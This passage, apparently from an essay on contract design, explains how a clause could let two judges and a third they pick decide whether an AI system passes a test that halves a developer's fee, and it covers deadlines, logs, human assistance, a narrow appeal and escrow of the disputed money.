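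Each company could appoint one judge, and those two could choose a third. The clause should set a deadline for their decision, perhaps 90 days, and state what happens if they miss it. Otherwise the developer could keep $1 billion a year by prolonging arguments about procedure. Either company should be able to request a test, because the cloud company gains when the fee halves and the developer has no reason to request a test that would cut its own income.

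The judges would need the complete logs of every task, the cost of running the system, and a record of any help it had from people. Restarting a crashed program would be maintenance, but an engineer who rewrote the instructions after seeing a poor answer would have done part of the task. If the developer withheld logs for a task, the judges could count it as a success for the system, since the developer would want the system to fail.

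An appeal should be narrow. An arbitrator could check only whether the judges had followed the procedure and counted correctly. If the facts changed, a company could ask for a new decision, much as the EU AI Act lets a developer whose model the Commission has classified as a systemic risk ask for a reassessment after six months. During an appeal, the cloud company could pay the developer the undisputed $1 billion a year and put the other $1 billion into an account that neither side controls. The winner would receive that money with interest, so neither company would profit from prolonging the appeal.
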